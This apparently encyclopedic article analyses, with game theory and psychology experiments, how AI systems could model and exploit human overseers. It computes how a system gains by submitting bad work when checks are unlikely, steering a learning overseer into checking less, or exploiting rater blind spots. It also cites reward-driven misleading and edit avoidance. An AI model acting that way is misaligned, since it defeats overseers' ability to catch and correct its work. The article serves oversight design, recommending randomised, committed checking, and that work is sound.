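# How exploitable human overseers are to AI systems that model their response patterns

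## What it means for an overseer to be exploitable

Human overseers rate, check and approve what AI systems produce. Some are contractors who score a chatbot's answers for a training run. Others are programmers who decide, many times a day, whether an AI agent may run a command or whether its code is good enough to keep. Most overseers deal with the same system repeatedly, and people who often make the same kind of decision tend to follow patterns. An overseer is exploitable when a system that has learned those patterns can gain from them.

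In the code editor Cursor, an AI model named Tab proposes the next edit as a programmer types, and the programmer either accepts it with a keystroke or keeps typing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company trains Tab on these responses. In the paper's simplified version, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. A model that maximises reward therefore shows a suggestion only when p is above 25%, which requires some estimate of p. The engineers did not build a separate estimator; they presume that the model forms an estimate internally. The company needs about two hours to release a new version and collect the next batch of responses.

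### What a system could learn about its overseer

Tab learns mainly which suggestions people accept. A system in its position could also learn when and where the overseer checks. A reviewer who reads the changed code but never the tests, or who skims on Friday afternoons, reveals where a mistake will go unnoticed. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, found that those who monitor an agent's output and step in when necessary read its approval requests less carefully. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of that coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The evidence on checking patterns comes from the game theory of inspection, laboratory experiments on how randomly people choose and how well machines predict their choices, and observation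 of inspectors at work.

What the overseer will approve is a separate matter, because it concerns items that the overseer does look at. The system gains if approval does not match quality. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions to AI assistants, cautions that a run of approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A system that learns from these verdicts learns the effects of fatigue along with the overseer's preferences. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that train models on human approval, tests of whether models act on beliefs about their graders (a grader is whatever scores a model's output, whether a person, a program or another model), and comparisons between general models of people and models of one individual.

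Finally, a system could learn to steer the overseer, which means choosing what a person experiences so that their later choices move toward a target. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a guard program that sends its human reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. Each request uses up attention and makes the reviewer more likely to approve without checking, so a system that controlled the flow of requests could wear the reviewer down with harmless ones before sending the one that matters. These results come from modelling, not from a study of real reviewers. But real reviewers' responses do drift. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that 400 repeat reviewers of AI-written code approved more and commented less as they gained experience, though nobody was steering them and the code may have improved. The main evidence on how far such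 drift could go comes from laboratory experiments in which machines deliberately steer people's choices.

### Exploitability in rock-paper-scissors

Game theory has an exact measure of how much a person loses by having a pattern, and rock-paper-scissors is the easiest example. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the two players' scores always add up to zero, so game theorists call it a zero-sum game.

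In an example from *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023), an opponent plays rock 25 times, paper 60 times and scissors 15 times over 100 rounds. The obvious guess is that the opponent's next move will be rock, paper or scissors with probabilities of 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15. That guess is an opponent model, a learned prediction of what another party will do next, given what has happened so far. If it is right, scissors beats paper 60% of the time and loses to rock 25% of the time, for an average of 0.35 points a round. Paper would earn 0.10 and rock would lose 0.45, so scissors is the best reply, the move with the highest average payoff against this opponent.

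If a player chooses each move at random with probability one third, every reply wins, loses and ties equally often, so no reply does better than another. When both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy, and their pair of randomised strategies is called a mixed-strategy equilibrium. The value of the game is what a player earns on average when both sides play optimally, which here is zero. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines the exploitability of a strategy as the difference between the value of the game and the strategy's payoff in the worst case. For the player who favours paper, the worst case is an opponent who always plays scissors, so the exploitability is 0 − (−0.35), or 0.35 points a round. Over 100 rounds, that opponent could expect to finish with 35 more wins than losses, a margin that psychologists who study the game call the win count differential.

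Two players can be equally predictable but not equally exploitable. *Formalizing Opponent Modeling with the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game* (Brockbank and Vul, 2021) compares two players who both choose rock 60% of the time. The first chooses paper 30% of the time and scissors 10%, while the second chooses paper 10% and scissors 30%. They are equally predictable as measured by entropy, the standard measure of randomness. Yet always playing paper earns an average of 0.5 a round against the first and only 0.3 against the second, because the second chooses scissors more often. Similarly, an overseer's behaviour may have a strong regularity that is of little use for exploiting them.

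The order of moves also matters. Someone who cycles through rock, paper and scissors plays each exactly a third of the time. An opponent model that only counts moves can't distinguish this person from a perfect equilibrium player, but one that also uses the previous move wins every round. A reviewer who checks exactly every fifth item is predictable in the same way. So a person who passes one test of randomness may fail another, and any measure of exploitability depends on what information the opponent model uses. Real systems use recent history. GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, had a filter that scored each suggestion on 11 features, including whether the programmer had accepted the previous one. Jackson and colleagues guess that the score predicted whether the programmer would accept the suggestion.

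Acting on an opponent model also carries a risk because, as *StratFormer* (2026) points out, a best reply can be highly exploitable if the model is wrong. The player who has settled on scissors loses every round once the opponent moves to rock. One cautious method in *Nonparametric Strategy Test* plays the equilibrium for a set number of rounds while it counts the opponent's moves, and only then switches to the best reply. Exploitability assumes a reply that is exactly right, so it is an upper limit on what a real opponent will gain.

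### Leverage

Exploitability is not quite the right measure for oversight, because a system can benefit from an overseer's limits without modeling her. Suppose an overseer has time to read only one item in ten and picks the items at random. Most bad work will get past her, so a system that cuts corners will benefit, but modeling her would not help it because her choices are unpredictable. She needs more time to review, since her selection is already random.

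Leverage excludes that part of the gain. It is the extra payoff a system gets by modelling an overseer, compared with what it would get from one who works just as hard but whose choices no system can predict. For checking, the comparison is with someone who reads the same number of items, chosen at random. For steering, it is with an overseer whose later responses do not depend on what the system showed her before. For approval, it is with someone who makes as many mistakes, scattered at random. For example, a rater might accept one wrong answer in five, always the ones in a confident tone. Her false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that she accepts as right, is 20%. A system that learns this can write every wrong answer confidently and raise the rate to 100%. If she made the same number of mistakes at random, a confident tone would make no difference and the rate would stay at 20%.

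In rock-paper-scissors, playing unpredictably is the same as playing the equilibrium strategy, so exploitability and leverage agree against a perfect opponent. In oversight they can differ considerably. An overseer who checks too little, but at random, is exploitable yet gives a system no leverage. Leverage also depends on the system, because one with a poor model of its overseer may gain nothing from using that model, or may lose by it.

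### RLHF and the reward model

Many AI systems have already been trained against a model of their overseers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to score well on human ratings or on a prediction of them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which they preferred. A neural network learned to predict the answers, and the agent learned to behave in ways that scored well on the prediction. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) did the same with the language model GPT-3. Raters from a team of about 40 contractors ranked its outputs, a reward model learned to predict which output a rater would prefer, and further training pushed GPT-3 toward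 outputs that the reward model scored highly.

The reward model is therefore a learned model of raters' responses. In Christiano and colleagues' version, its scores have meaning only as predictions of which of two clips a person will prefer. Equal scores mean even odds, and a one-point lead means a chance of about 73%. The researchers also allowed for lapses by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. Such a reward model is cruder than a full opponent model because it pools many raters and has no information on when anyone checks, but it does capture what raters approve, including their blind spots. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between what developers truly want, such as a correct answer, what hurried raters reward, and the automatic score that stands in for the raters during training. That score inherits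 the raters' weaknesses, so a model that learns to exploit it may end up exploiting the raters too.

### Why oversight is not a pure contest

In oversight, unlike in rock-paper-scissors, both sides can gain from the same outcome. When a programmer accepts a good suggestion, the programmer gets working code and the system gets its reward, so better prediction also serves the programmer. After training on users' verdicts, the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. A pattern that would lose a rock-paper-scissors player points in every round harms an overseer only on outputs where the reward and the overseer's interests diverge. This is the main reason to be careful about applying figures from zero-sum games to oversight.

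*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models oversight as a coordination problem. At each step an agent either acts or asks, while a human either trusts or oversees, and a correction happens only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that gains by acting more independently cannot make the human worse off. The conditions are demanding, since a single shared function has to track what each side gains by changing its own behaviour, and asking has to be a burden. Overman and Bayati offer these conditions as a specification for designers to meet, so the proof gives no assurance about systems that weren't built to meet them.

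A system can also gain at an overseer's expense without trying to win. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes Composer, Cursor's coding agent, which the company retrains on users' responses as often as every five hours. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it could not be penalized for code it had not written. Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Users often need such questions, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking them, and its rate of editing fell until the engineers changed the reward. This could happen without any plan against the users, because training reinforced whatever behavior went along with fewer bad scores.

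An AI's ability to predict its overseer's response can do harm even when both want the same thing. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a hypothetical warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. The grab gains the robot and its human operator a shared 430 points if the shelf is sound, and loses them 840 if a bracket is about to give way. The operator cannot see the bracket and puts the chance of a fault at 30%, so she expects the grab to gain 49 points on average and would allow it even if the robot asked. The robot's sensors show that the bracket is failing, but asking would lose them 100 points, and the robot can foresee that she would say yes. It therefore grabs the item without asking, and the stack falls. If they had agreed beforehand that the robot would ask only when it had found a danger, she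 would have stopped it, and they would have lost only the 100 points.

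## What game theory says a predictor can gain

Exploitability, the most that a predictor can gain from a player's habits in a zero-sum game, has a compact formula. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, give it for a strategy σ as

exploitability(σ) = max over τ of u(σ, τ) − v

Here u(σ, τ) is the opponent's average payoff for answering σ with the strategy τ, and v is the value of the game to the opponent. Exploitability is never negative, because the opponent can always play optimally and earn at least v. In rock-paper-scissors v is zero, so the exploitability is the average payoff of the best reply.

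The two players in the earlier example, who both choose rock 60% of the time, have the same entropy because entropy does not depend on which move has which probability, but a predictor can gain more from one than from the other. Against the player who chooses paper 30% of the time and scissors 10%, paper earns a net 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 wins a round, while rock loses 0.2 and scissors loses 0.3. Against the player who chooses paper 10% of the time and scissors 30%, paper earns 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, rock earns 0.2 and scissors loses 0.5. *Building Mental Models of Others Over Repeated Interactions* (Brockbank, 2023) gives the same values of 0.5 and 0.3 for the best replies, but names scissors as the best reply in the second case, where it is the worst.

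Brockbank also extends the calculation to patterns that depend on what has just happened. For each context, such as the player's previous move, the calculation takes the average payoff of the best reply, then averages these payoffs according to how often each context occurs. Adding context can never lower the result, since a predictor can ignore it, and for the player who cycles through the three moves it raises the result from 0 to 1.

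### An inspection example

Inspection games model an inspector with limited time and someone who would gain by breaking the rules if nobody looked. In a simple version for AI oversight, an AI system submits one piece of work each round, which it can do properly or badly. Proper work earns it nothing extra. A bad submission earns 1 if the overseer does not check it and loses 2 if she does. When she checks with probability q, a bad submission earns (1 − q) − 2q = 1 − 3q on average, which is zero at q = 1/3. If she checks each item with that probability, regardless of what happened before, the system gains nothing even if it knows her rate and her whole history.

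Now suppose that she never checks two items in a row and otherwise checks half the time. She still checks a third of all items, because her share of checks s satisfies s = ½(1 − s), which gives s = 1/3. But she never checks the item right after a check. A system that submits bad work only there earns 1 in a third of the rounds, so its leverage is 1/3 per round. A weaker pattern gives the system less. If she checks at a rate of 0.2 after a check and 0.4 otherwise, the average is again one third, but a bad submission right after a check is worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the system's leverage is 0.4 × 1/3 = 0.133 per round.

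The overseer's protection therefore depends on her lowest check rate in any situation the system can recognise, not on her average rate. Even if the reviewer who never reads the tests checks half of what she receives, the system still earns 1 every time it submits bad tests.

A system can also exploit a fixed quota of checks, even when the overseer chooses at random which items to check. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses a classic problem in which an inspector must spread a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of periods, while the other side counts the inspections. If an overseer checks one random item in every batch of three, each item has a one-in-three chance of being checked, but once the system has seen the check, it knows the rest of the batch will go unchecked. That leaves two items if the check falls on the first, one if it falls on the second and none if it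 falls on the third. The average is one item per batch, which is again 1/3 per round.

These gains shrink when the system cannot see which rounds the overseer checked. If it never finds out, it cannot tell the round after a check from any other, so every bad submission faces the average check rate of one third and gains nothing on average. In an intermediate case, the system may find out whether a round was checked only when it submits bad work in that round. Against the overseer who never checks twice in a row, its best plan after a bad submission gets through is then to wait one round and try again. The waiting round has an even chance of being checked, so the chance of a check on the next item is only one in four. If the overseer catches that attempt, the item after it will not be checked, so the system can safely submit bad work again. The plan gains 0.5 every 2.25 rounds on average,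 or 0.222 per round.

| How the overseer picks a third of the items | Gain per round if the system sees every check | Gain if it sees only the fate of its own bad work | Gain if it sees nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rate of 0.2 after a check, 0.4 otherwise | 0.133 | 0.083 | 0 |
| One from each batch of three | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0 |
| Never twice running, otherwise half the time | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0 |

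How much an AI system can observe about a reviewer depends on how people use it. A coding agent in a long session can read the reviewer's earlier comments and rejections, but a reviewer who reads carefully and approves without comment leaves no record of that care. A model trained on many people's pooled verdicts can learn that reviewers rarely read test files, but it can use the fact that a particular reviewer checked the last item only if its input records that.

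### How many observations a predictor needs

The figures so far assume that the system already knows the pattern. If the pattern is a fixed rule with no randomness, the system can learn it quickly. In *Winning Without Observing Payoffs*, Blum and Dutz (2024) describe a predictor that starts with a list of candidate rules, predicts the move that most of them give, and strikes out every rule that turns out wrong. Each mistaken prediction removes at least half of the list, so with a thousand candidates the predictor makes fewer than ten mistakes. Blum and Dutz also describe a player who always picks the move that would have beaten the opponent's last one. In rock-paper-scissors, that player loses every round after the first four, even to an opponent who starts out not knowing which moves beat which and never sees a score.

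Randomness makes learning much slower. To estimate a check rate near one third to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a predictor needs about 85 observations. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many. An overseer who never checks twice in a row can be detected fairly soon, because a random overseer would make eight checks without checking again in the next round only 4% of the time, and eight checks take about 24 rounds. The milder habit, with rates of 0.2 and 0.4, is harder to detect. To detect it four times out of five, a standard statistical test needs about 70 rounds that follow a check, or roughly 210 rounds in all.

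However, the system can act on a suspected pattern before confirming it. If the overseer checks exactly one third of items at random, the system loses nothing on average by making a bad submission based on a pattern that doesn't exist. If she checks 40% at random, it loses an average of 0.2 on each such guess. Checking slightly more often than the break-even rate therefore discourages the system from experimenting on her.

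Finer patterns need more data because they divide the same observations among more situations. If the overseer's behaviour depends on which of the last five items she checked, there are 32 possible histories, and 85 observations of each would take at least 2,700 rounds. If it also depends on the day of the week, the figure is above 13,000, which is more than most people will ever review for one system. Coarse habits are therefore easier to learn, as are habits that many overseers share, since a system can learn those from all of them at once.

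Fine patterns also look stronger in past data than they are. A perfectly random player's last 300 moves will be a little uneven by luck, and the best reply to that record would have earned about 0.05 a round. Dividing the record into nine contexts, according to what both players did in the round before, raises the apparent gain to about 0.15. None of it would carry over to the next 300 rounds, so any measurement of exploitability should use rounds that the predictor has not seen. A fine pattern can also repeat what a coarse one already shows, since someone who favours rock overall will tend to favour it after each particular move. Brockbank corrects for this by crediting a complex pattern only with what the simpler ones leave unexplained.

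More data will not help a predictor whose sample is biased. In poker, a player who folds does not show her cards. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (Guo, 2026) points out that a record of revealed hands therefore contains no folds. A predictor that counts only those hands will conclude that she never folds with a given card, and more of them will only make it more certain. To get better information, it has to pay to stay in hands that it would otherwise have ended. Under Guo's conditions, the number of hands it needs is proportional to 1/(rε²), where r is the rate at which hands reveal the missing information and ε is the margin of error. An AI system that learns of an overseer's checks only from written comments has a similar problem, because it will assume that work she read without commenting on was never read.

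A list of hypotheses that omits the opponent's real strategy can do as much damage. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) examines a common method that assumes the opponent is following one of a few sampled strategies. In one example, the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, but the sampled strategies do not include this one. As the rounds go on, the method assigns more and more probability to a strategy that plays rock 20% of the time and the other two moves 40% each. Scissors would earn an average of 0.2 a round against that strategy, but it averages zero against the real opponent.

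### What a learning overseer can guarantee

An overseer can adapt too, and in zero-sum games some ways of adapting come with a guarantee. In one of these, the Hedge algorithm, she keeps a running total of what each option would have earned so far and chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(η × total), where η sets how quickly she reacts. Her regret is the amount by which the best single option in hindsight would have beaten her actual earnings. Under Hedge, expected regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so the regret per round shrinks toward zero. Methods with this property are called no-regret learning.

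In rock-paper-scissors, low regret means low losses, because against any record of past moves at least one fixed move would have broken even or better. With a well-chosen η, a Hedge player can expect to lose at most about 47 points over 1,000 rounds, even to an opponent who knows the algorithm. The player who favours rock in the 60–30–10 proportions would lose 500 to a perfect predictor. *The Optimal Strategy Against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games* (Guo and Mu, 2023) works out the best play against Hedge in zero-sum games where each side has two moves. The opponent can calculate Hedge's exact probabilities in every round, and its best sequence of moves settles into a cycle that repeats until shortly before the end, but its gains still cannot exceed the bound.

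Overseers would find this hard to do, since someone who skips an item usually doesn't learn whether it was bad. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) proposes a hidden random review of outputs the auditor did not flag, to reveal errors the auditor missed.

When the two sides' payoffs do not sum to zero, the guarantee is weaker. In one version of the inspection example, the overseer loses 1 for each check and 10 for each bad item she misses, and catching a bad item saves the whole 10. In equilibrium she checks a third of the items, the system submits bad work a tenth of the time, and the system gains nothing on average. A patient system can do better by keeping its rate of bad work just under 10%, so that the overseer loses more by checking than she saves. A learning overseer will notice this and gradually stop checking, and the system then gains almost 0.1 per round. This is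 a simple case of steering, and it works because she learns correctly from what she sees.

The 0.1 is the system's Stackelberg value, the most that a player can earn by committing to a strategy and letting the other side choose its best reply. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that, under mild conditions, a player can secure essentially this much against any no-regret learner. They also proved that the player can get no more than this if the payoffs always add up to the same total, or if the learner has only two options, such as checking or not checking. If an overseer can skip, skim or read closely, the system can sometimes earn more than its Stackelberg value.

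Deng and colleagues show this with a game in which the learner chooses between Left, Middle and Right. When the other player, the optimizer, plays Top, Left earns the learner a tiny amount, Right earns nothing and Middle loses 1. When the optimizer plays Bottom, Left loses 1, Right earns nothing and Middle earns 1. Hedge and many similar methods are "mean-based", meaning they nearly always choose the option with the best total so far. Against such a learner, the optimizer plays Top for the first half of the game, and the learner settles on Left. The optimizer then switches to Bottom, Left's small lead soon disappears, and the learner moves to Right. Middle would now be the better choice, but its total is so far below zero that it takes the whole second half to recover. The optimizer earns 2 a round while the learner plays Right, and averages about 1 a round over the whole game, although the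 Stackelberg value is 0.

By the usual definition the learner has almost no regret, because no single option would have done noticeably better over the whole game. To meet a stricter standard, no-swap-regret, she must also have had little to gain from playing Middle in the rounds when she played Right. Deng and colleagues prove that a predictor can gain no more than the Stackelberg value against a learner who meets this standard. The example resembles a familiar failing in overseers, where a long record of good work makes close reading look worthless and newer evidence takes a long time to outweigh that record. The payoffs are artificial, though, and the theorem doesn't imply that real oversight has the same structure.

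An exploiter also has to find the right strategy. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives a game in which the number of rounds needed to find the best commitment against some mean-based learners grows exponentially with the number of actions. Against learners who meet the stricter standard, it grows only polynomially, so the best strategy may be harder to find against the learners who can lose more. Deng and colleagues' result is for two players. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) shows that the Stackelberg guarantee can fail with three, which is a modest argument for having more than one overseer.

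In the inspection example, the overseer does better to commit to a checking rate than to learn one. If she announces that she will check slightly more than a third of items at random, and keeps to it, the system has no reason to submit bad work, and she loses about 0.33 per round to checking. The overseer who has learned to stop checking loses about 1 per round, because a tenth of the items are bad and she loses 10 on each. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this kind of commitment "leadership" and find that it applies naturally to inspection.

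Commitment also determines what heavier penalties achieve. If a caught bad submission set the system back 9 instead of 2, the break-even check rate would fall from one third to one tenth. Without commitment, the overseer would check less, and the equilibrium rate of bad work would stay at 10%, because it depends only on her own payoffs. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* calls this the "paradox of penalties". With commitment, she could deter bad work altogether with less than a third as many checks as before.

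### The predictor's own risk

To exploit a pattern, a predictor has to depart from safe play, which makes it exploitable too. For example, an overseer could avoid checking two items in a row until the system relies on that pattern, and then start checking the item after each check. Each bad submission she catches this way cancels the gain from two that got through. Guo and Mu mention that researchers call this the "get-taught-and-exploited problem".

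A predictor can limit this risk and keep much of the gain. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) calls a strategy in a two-player zero-sum game safe if it earns at least the value of the game in the worst case, and ε-safe if it falls short by at most ε. Against the 60–30–10 player, always playing paper earns an average of 0.5 a round but could lose 1. Playing paper two thirds of the time and rock one third earns an average of 0.267 a round and loses at most 0.333 on average. This mix keeps more than half of the gain with a third of the possible loss.

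In larger games, the trade-off between gain and risk can be even better. Li and Huang tested programs on Leduc hold'em, a miniature form of poker, using a method that plans for an opponent who follows the predicted strategy with probability p and otherwise may play anything. Against one strongly flawed opponent, setting p to 0.5 captured 46% of the full gain with 6% of the exploitability. Their complete program raises p only as evidence builds up, and calculates the worst case of each new strategy before using it. Across 24 scripted opponents, it earned 6.2 times as much as a rule that required firm proof, and it never exceeded its risk limit.

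A player can also exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) describes algorithms by Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm that track the "gifts" an opponent has made through mistakes. The player stakes only those winnings, so their expected total doesn't fall below what safe play would have earned. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) uses a different method to prove that a player can exploit weak strategies in repeated zero-sum games with essentially no expected risk.

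An overseer therefore cannot rely on the risk of a trap to deter a careful system. It may help her more that these guarantees hold only in zero-sum games. If discovery could lead to retraining or withdrawal, the system might lose 99 for every 1 it could gain, and a check rate of 1% would be enough to remove any expected gain from bad work.

### Randomising by device

The overseer can best protect herself by letting a program decide what she checks. The program draws a random number for each item, independently of earlier draws, and she checks the item if the number falls below a threshold. A system that knows the threshold and every past result still cannot predict the next check. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends adding random samples to audits triggered by suspicious behaviour, because agents may otherwise learn to behave well only when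 they expect scrutiny. Some real patrols and inspections already work similarly.

The check rate can vary by item. If the system gains g when a bad submission gets through and loses L when the overseer catches it, the break-even check rate is g/(g + L). With a penalty of 2, an item that could gain the system 6 needs a check rate of 75%, while one that could gain it 1 needs 33%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise recommends concentrating audits where faults are likely. Varying the rate gives a predictor nothing to exploit as long as the overseer checks each kind of item at or above its break-even rate and chooses which items of that kind to check at random.

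Keeping the guarantee means accepting an uneven workload. With independent draws at a rate of one third, a batch of 30 items will usually bring between 5 and 15 checks, and an overseer who skips some of them to even out her workload reintroduces a pattern. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* combines two tests that she can use to look for patterns in her own records. One compares how often each choice occurs with the intended rate, and the other counts unbroken runs of the same choice. An overseer who checks at the intended rate but never twice in a row would pass the frequency test and, over enough rounds, fail the runs test.

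Random selection doesn't reduce the overseer's errors of judgment on the items she checks. If these errors are random, she can make up for them by checking more items. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example in which an auditor inspects 8 of 20 controls and spots a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time, so the chance of catching any given fault is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. With the same 80% detection rate, the overseer in the inspection example would have to check 42% of items instead of 33%. False alarms, which models like those in *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) also include, raise the figure further because they punish good work. If she also wrongly flagged one in ten of the good items she checked, with the same penalty of 2, she would have to check 45%.

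If the overseer's errors follow a pattern that the system has learned, as with the rater who accepts confident wrong answers, no check rate is high enough to deter bad submissions. A bad submission whose fault she never notices earns the system 1 whether or not she checks it.

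## Experiments on how randomly people choose

An overseer who does not use a random-number program has to make up her own random choices about what to check. Psychologists have tested how well people do this since at least the 1950s, usually by asking them to call out or write down a series that could pass for tosses of a fair coin. *Generation of Random Sequences by Human Subjects* (Wagenaar, 1972) reviewed 15 publications on these experiments. Nearly all found systematic departures from randomness, and in most of them people alternated too often and so produced too few long runs of the same choice. The one clear exception asked people to stamp one of two symbols on cards. Wagenaar suspected that bored participants had kept hold of the same stamp, which would have cancelled out the usual tendency to switch.

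Bar-Hillel and Wagenaar describe the idea behind this habit in *The perception of randomness* (1991). People expect even a short stretch of a random series to look random, with about as many heads as tails and no long runs. Suppose someone with this idea invents 20 tosses:

H T H H T T H T H T T H T H H T H T T H

Heads and tails appear ten times each, as they might with a fair coin, but the side changes on 14 of the 19 tosses after the first, where a fair coin would average 9.5 changes. No run is longer than two, while 98% of 20-toss series from a fair coin contain a run of three or more. A predictor that always guessed the opposite of the last toss would be right 14 times out of 19, including every time the same side had just come up twice.

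Real habits are usually milder. *Mixed-Strategy Equilibrium (MSE)*, a set of lecture slides on this research, gives the estimated chance of another head as 0.42 after one head, 0.32 after two and 0.21 after three. If tails follow the same pattern, and runs longer than three are as likely to end as runs of three, a predictor who always guessed a switch would be right about 63% of the time. In matching pennies, where one player wins a point by matching the other's choice of heads or tails and loses a point otherwise, the predictor would gain about 0.26 points a round on average.

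An overseer who alternates too much between choices may not notice the habit when she reviews her own record. In several of the studies Wagenaar reviewed, people who had to pick the truly random series from a set preferred ones that alternated too much.

### Competition, feedback and practice

People randomise better when they have an opponent. In 1992 Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu compared three tasks: playing matching pennies for 150 rounds, writing down all 150 moves before the game began, and imitating 150 coin tosses with no game. According to *Mixed-Strategy Equilibrium (MSE)*, statistical tests rejected randomness for 40% of people in the first task, 65% in the second and 80% in the third. Having something to win seems to help a little, and responding to an opponent round by round seems to help more.

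People who fail to choose randomly may lose little against a human opponent. In Barry O'Neill's 1987 experiment, 25 pairs of people played a simple card game 105 times, and the winner of each round received a nickel. When James Brown and Robert Rosenthal reanalysed the results, they found that earlier rounds influenced the choices of 62% of the players, but only 8% showed any sign of anticipating what their opponent was about to do. An AI system that keeps a record of every round could use statistical analysis to find the patterns that human opponents barely used.

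Feedback can also create habits. Dyson, Wilbiks and colleagues (2016), in *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors*, had 31 people play 225 rounds against a computer that played the equilibrium strategy. After a loss or a draw, players were more likely to change their move than to repeat it. After a draw, they tended to choose the move that would have beaten their last one. The computer never exploited these habits, so players had no reason to drop them.

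The habits also differ from person to person. Sundvall and Dyson (2022), in *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, tested 40 people against a computer that nobody could exploit and found that they played almost randomly as a group. But some players tended to repeat their move after losing while others tended to change it, and these biases partly cancelled out in the average. Only about a quarter of the players passed every test for such biases, whereas most truly random players would have. A system that works with one overseer for months could learn her habit, even if overseers on average have none.

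Practice can remove the patterns in people's choices if the feedback is detailed enough. In Neuringer's *Can People Behave "Randomly"?* (1986), seven students each typed a series of 6,000 ones and twos, and every series failed at least two of five statistical tests. The students then kept typing, and after every 100 keypresses Neuringer showed them how their results on the five statistics compared with those of a random-number generator. All seven matched the generator after 166 to 483 sets of 100 keypresses.

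Four high-school students did the same with ten statistics. They also passed, but a stricter test then showed that they were producing too many extreme values, which took them between 203 and 1,143 more sets to correct. Neuringer notes that no set of tests can prove a finite sequence random. It would be easier for an employer to give overseers a random-number program than to give them this much feedback.

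One student whose results Neuringer shows in detail switched keys too seldom at first. Neuringer thinks this happened because it was easy to press the same key again very quickly. Together with the card-stamping experiment, this suggests that whether people repeat or alternate too much depends partly on which response takes less effort. If an overseer's easiest response is to approve again, she may fall into long runs of approval.

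### A game against a predicting computer

*Characterizing human random-sequence generation* (Wong, Merholz and Maoz, 2021) tested whether people choose more randomly when a computer is trying to predict their choices. The researchers excluded 12 students whose sequences had outlying scores, leaving 141. Each student chose rock, paper or scissors 200 times as randomly as possible, played 200 rounds against a computer, then repeated the first task. They had half a second for each choice.

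In the game, 51 students played a computer that predicted their next move from patterns in their past moves and results. Another 48 played the same computer after being warned that it would do this and that they had to be as random as possible to win. The remaining 42 played a computer that mostly cycled through the three moves, and most of these students beat it.

Wong and colleagues measured how random each student's sequence was by compressing it. A compression program replaces repeated stretches of a sequence with shorter codes, so a sequence with patterns shrinks more than a random one. They divided the compressed length of each student's sequence by the average compressed length of 1,000 pseudo-random sequences generated by a computer. A score near 1 means that the student's sequence was about as hard to compress as the computer's. Scores for 95% of the computer's sequences fell between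 0.973 and 1.027.

Both groups that faced the predicting computer had average scores within this range during the game and below it before and after. The students' improvement in run length lasted, with runs as long after the game as during it. But their compression scores dropped back, so other patterns must have returned. The students' own ratings of how random they had been were almost unrelated to their scores.

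The warning made no detectable difference to the scores or to the results of the game, but excluding outliers may have hidden an effect. Wong and colleagues removed 10 of the 61 unwarned students and only 2 of the 50 warned students. If the warning mainly kept a few people from playing very predictably, these exclusions would have made the groups look more alike.

The computer beat nearly all of the students, even though their compression scores suggest that they had become unpredictable. Each player started with 100 points, gaining one for each round won and losing one for each round lost. The unwarned students finished with an average of 75.8 points and the warned students with 78.8, so they lost about 0.12 and 0.11 points a round. Only 3 of the 51 unwarned students and 4 of the 48 warned students finished ahead of the computer. A random player would have done so nearly 40% of the time,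 even allowing for the points that the computer received when a player pressed a key too late or hit the wrong one. The students' losses show the least that they could be exploited, since a better predictor might have won more.

A sequence can pass the compression test and still be predictable because a modest habit barely affects its compressed length. Suppose a player repeats her last move 25% of the time instead of 33%, and otherwise chooses at random. If she has just played rock, her chances of playing rock, paper and scissors are 25%, 37.5% and 37.5%. A predictor who plays scissors therefore gains 0.375 − 0.25 = 0.125 points on average, which is about what the students lost. But even a perfect compression program could shorten a long sequence of her moves by only about 1.5% more than a random one, so her score would be about 0.985, well within the range.

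The range is also too wide for judging a group, because it shows where single computer-generated sequences fall. The average of 50 such sequences would almost always be within 0.005 of 1. A group average of 0.98 would pass the test, even though truly random players would almost never average so low.

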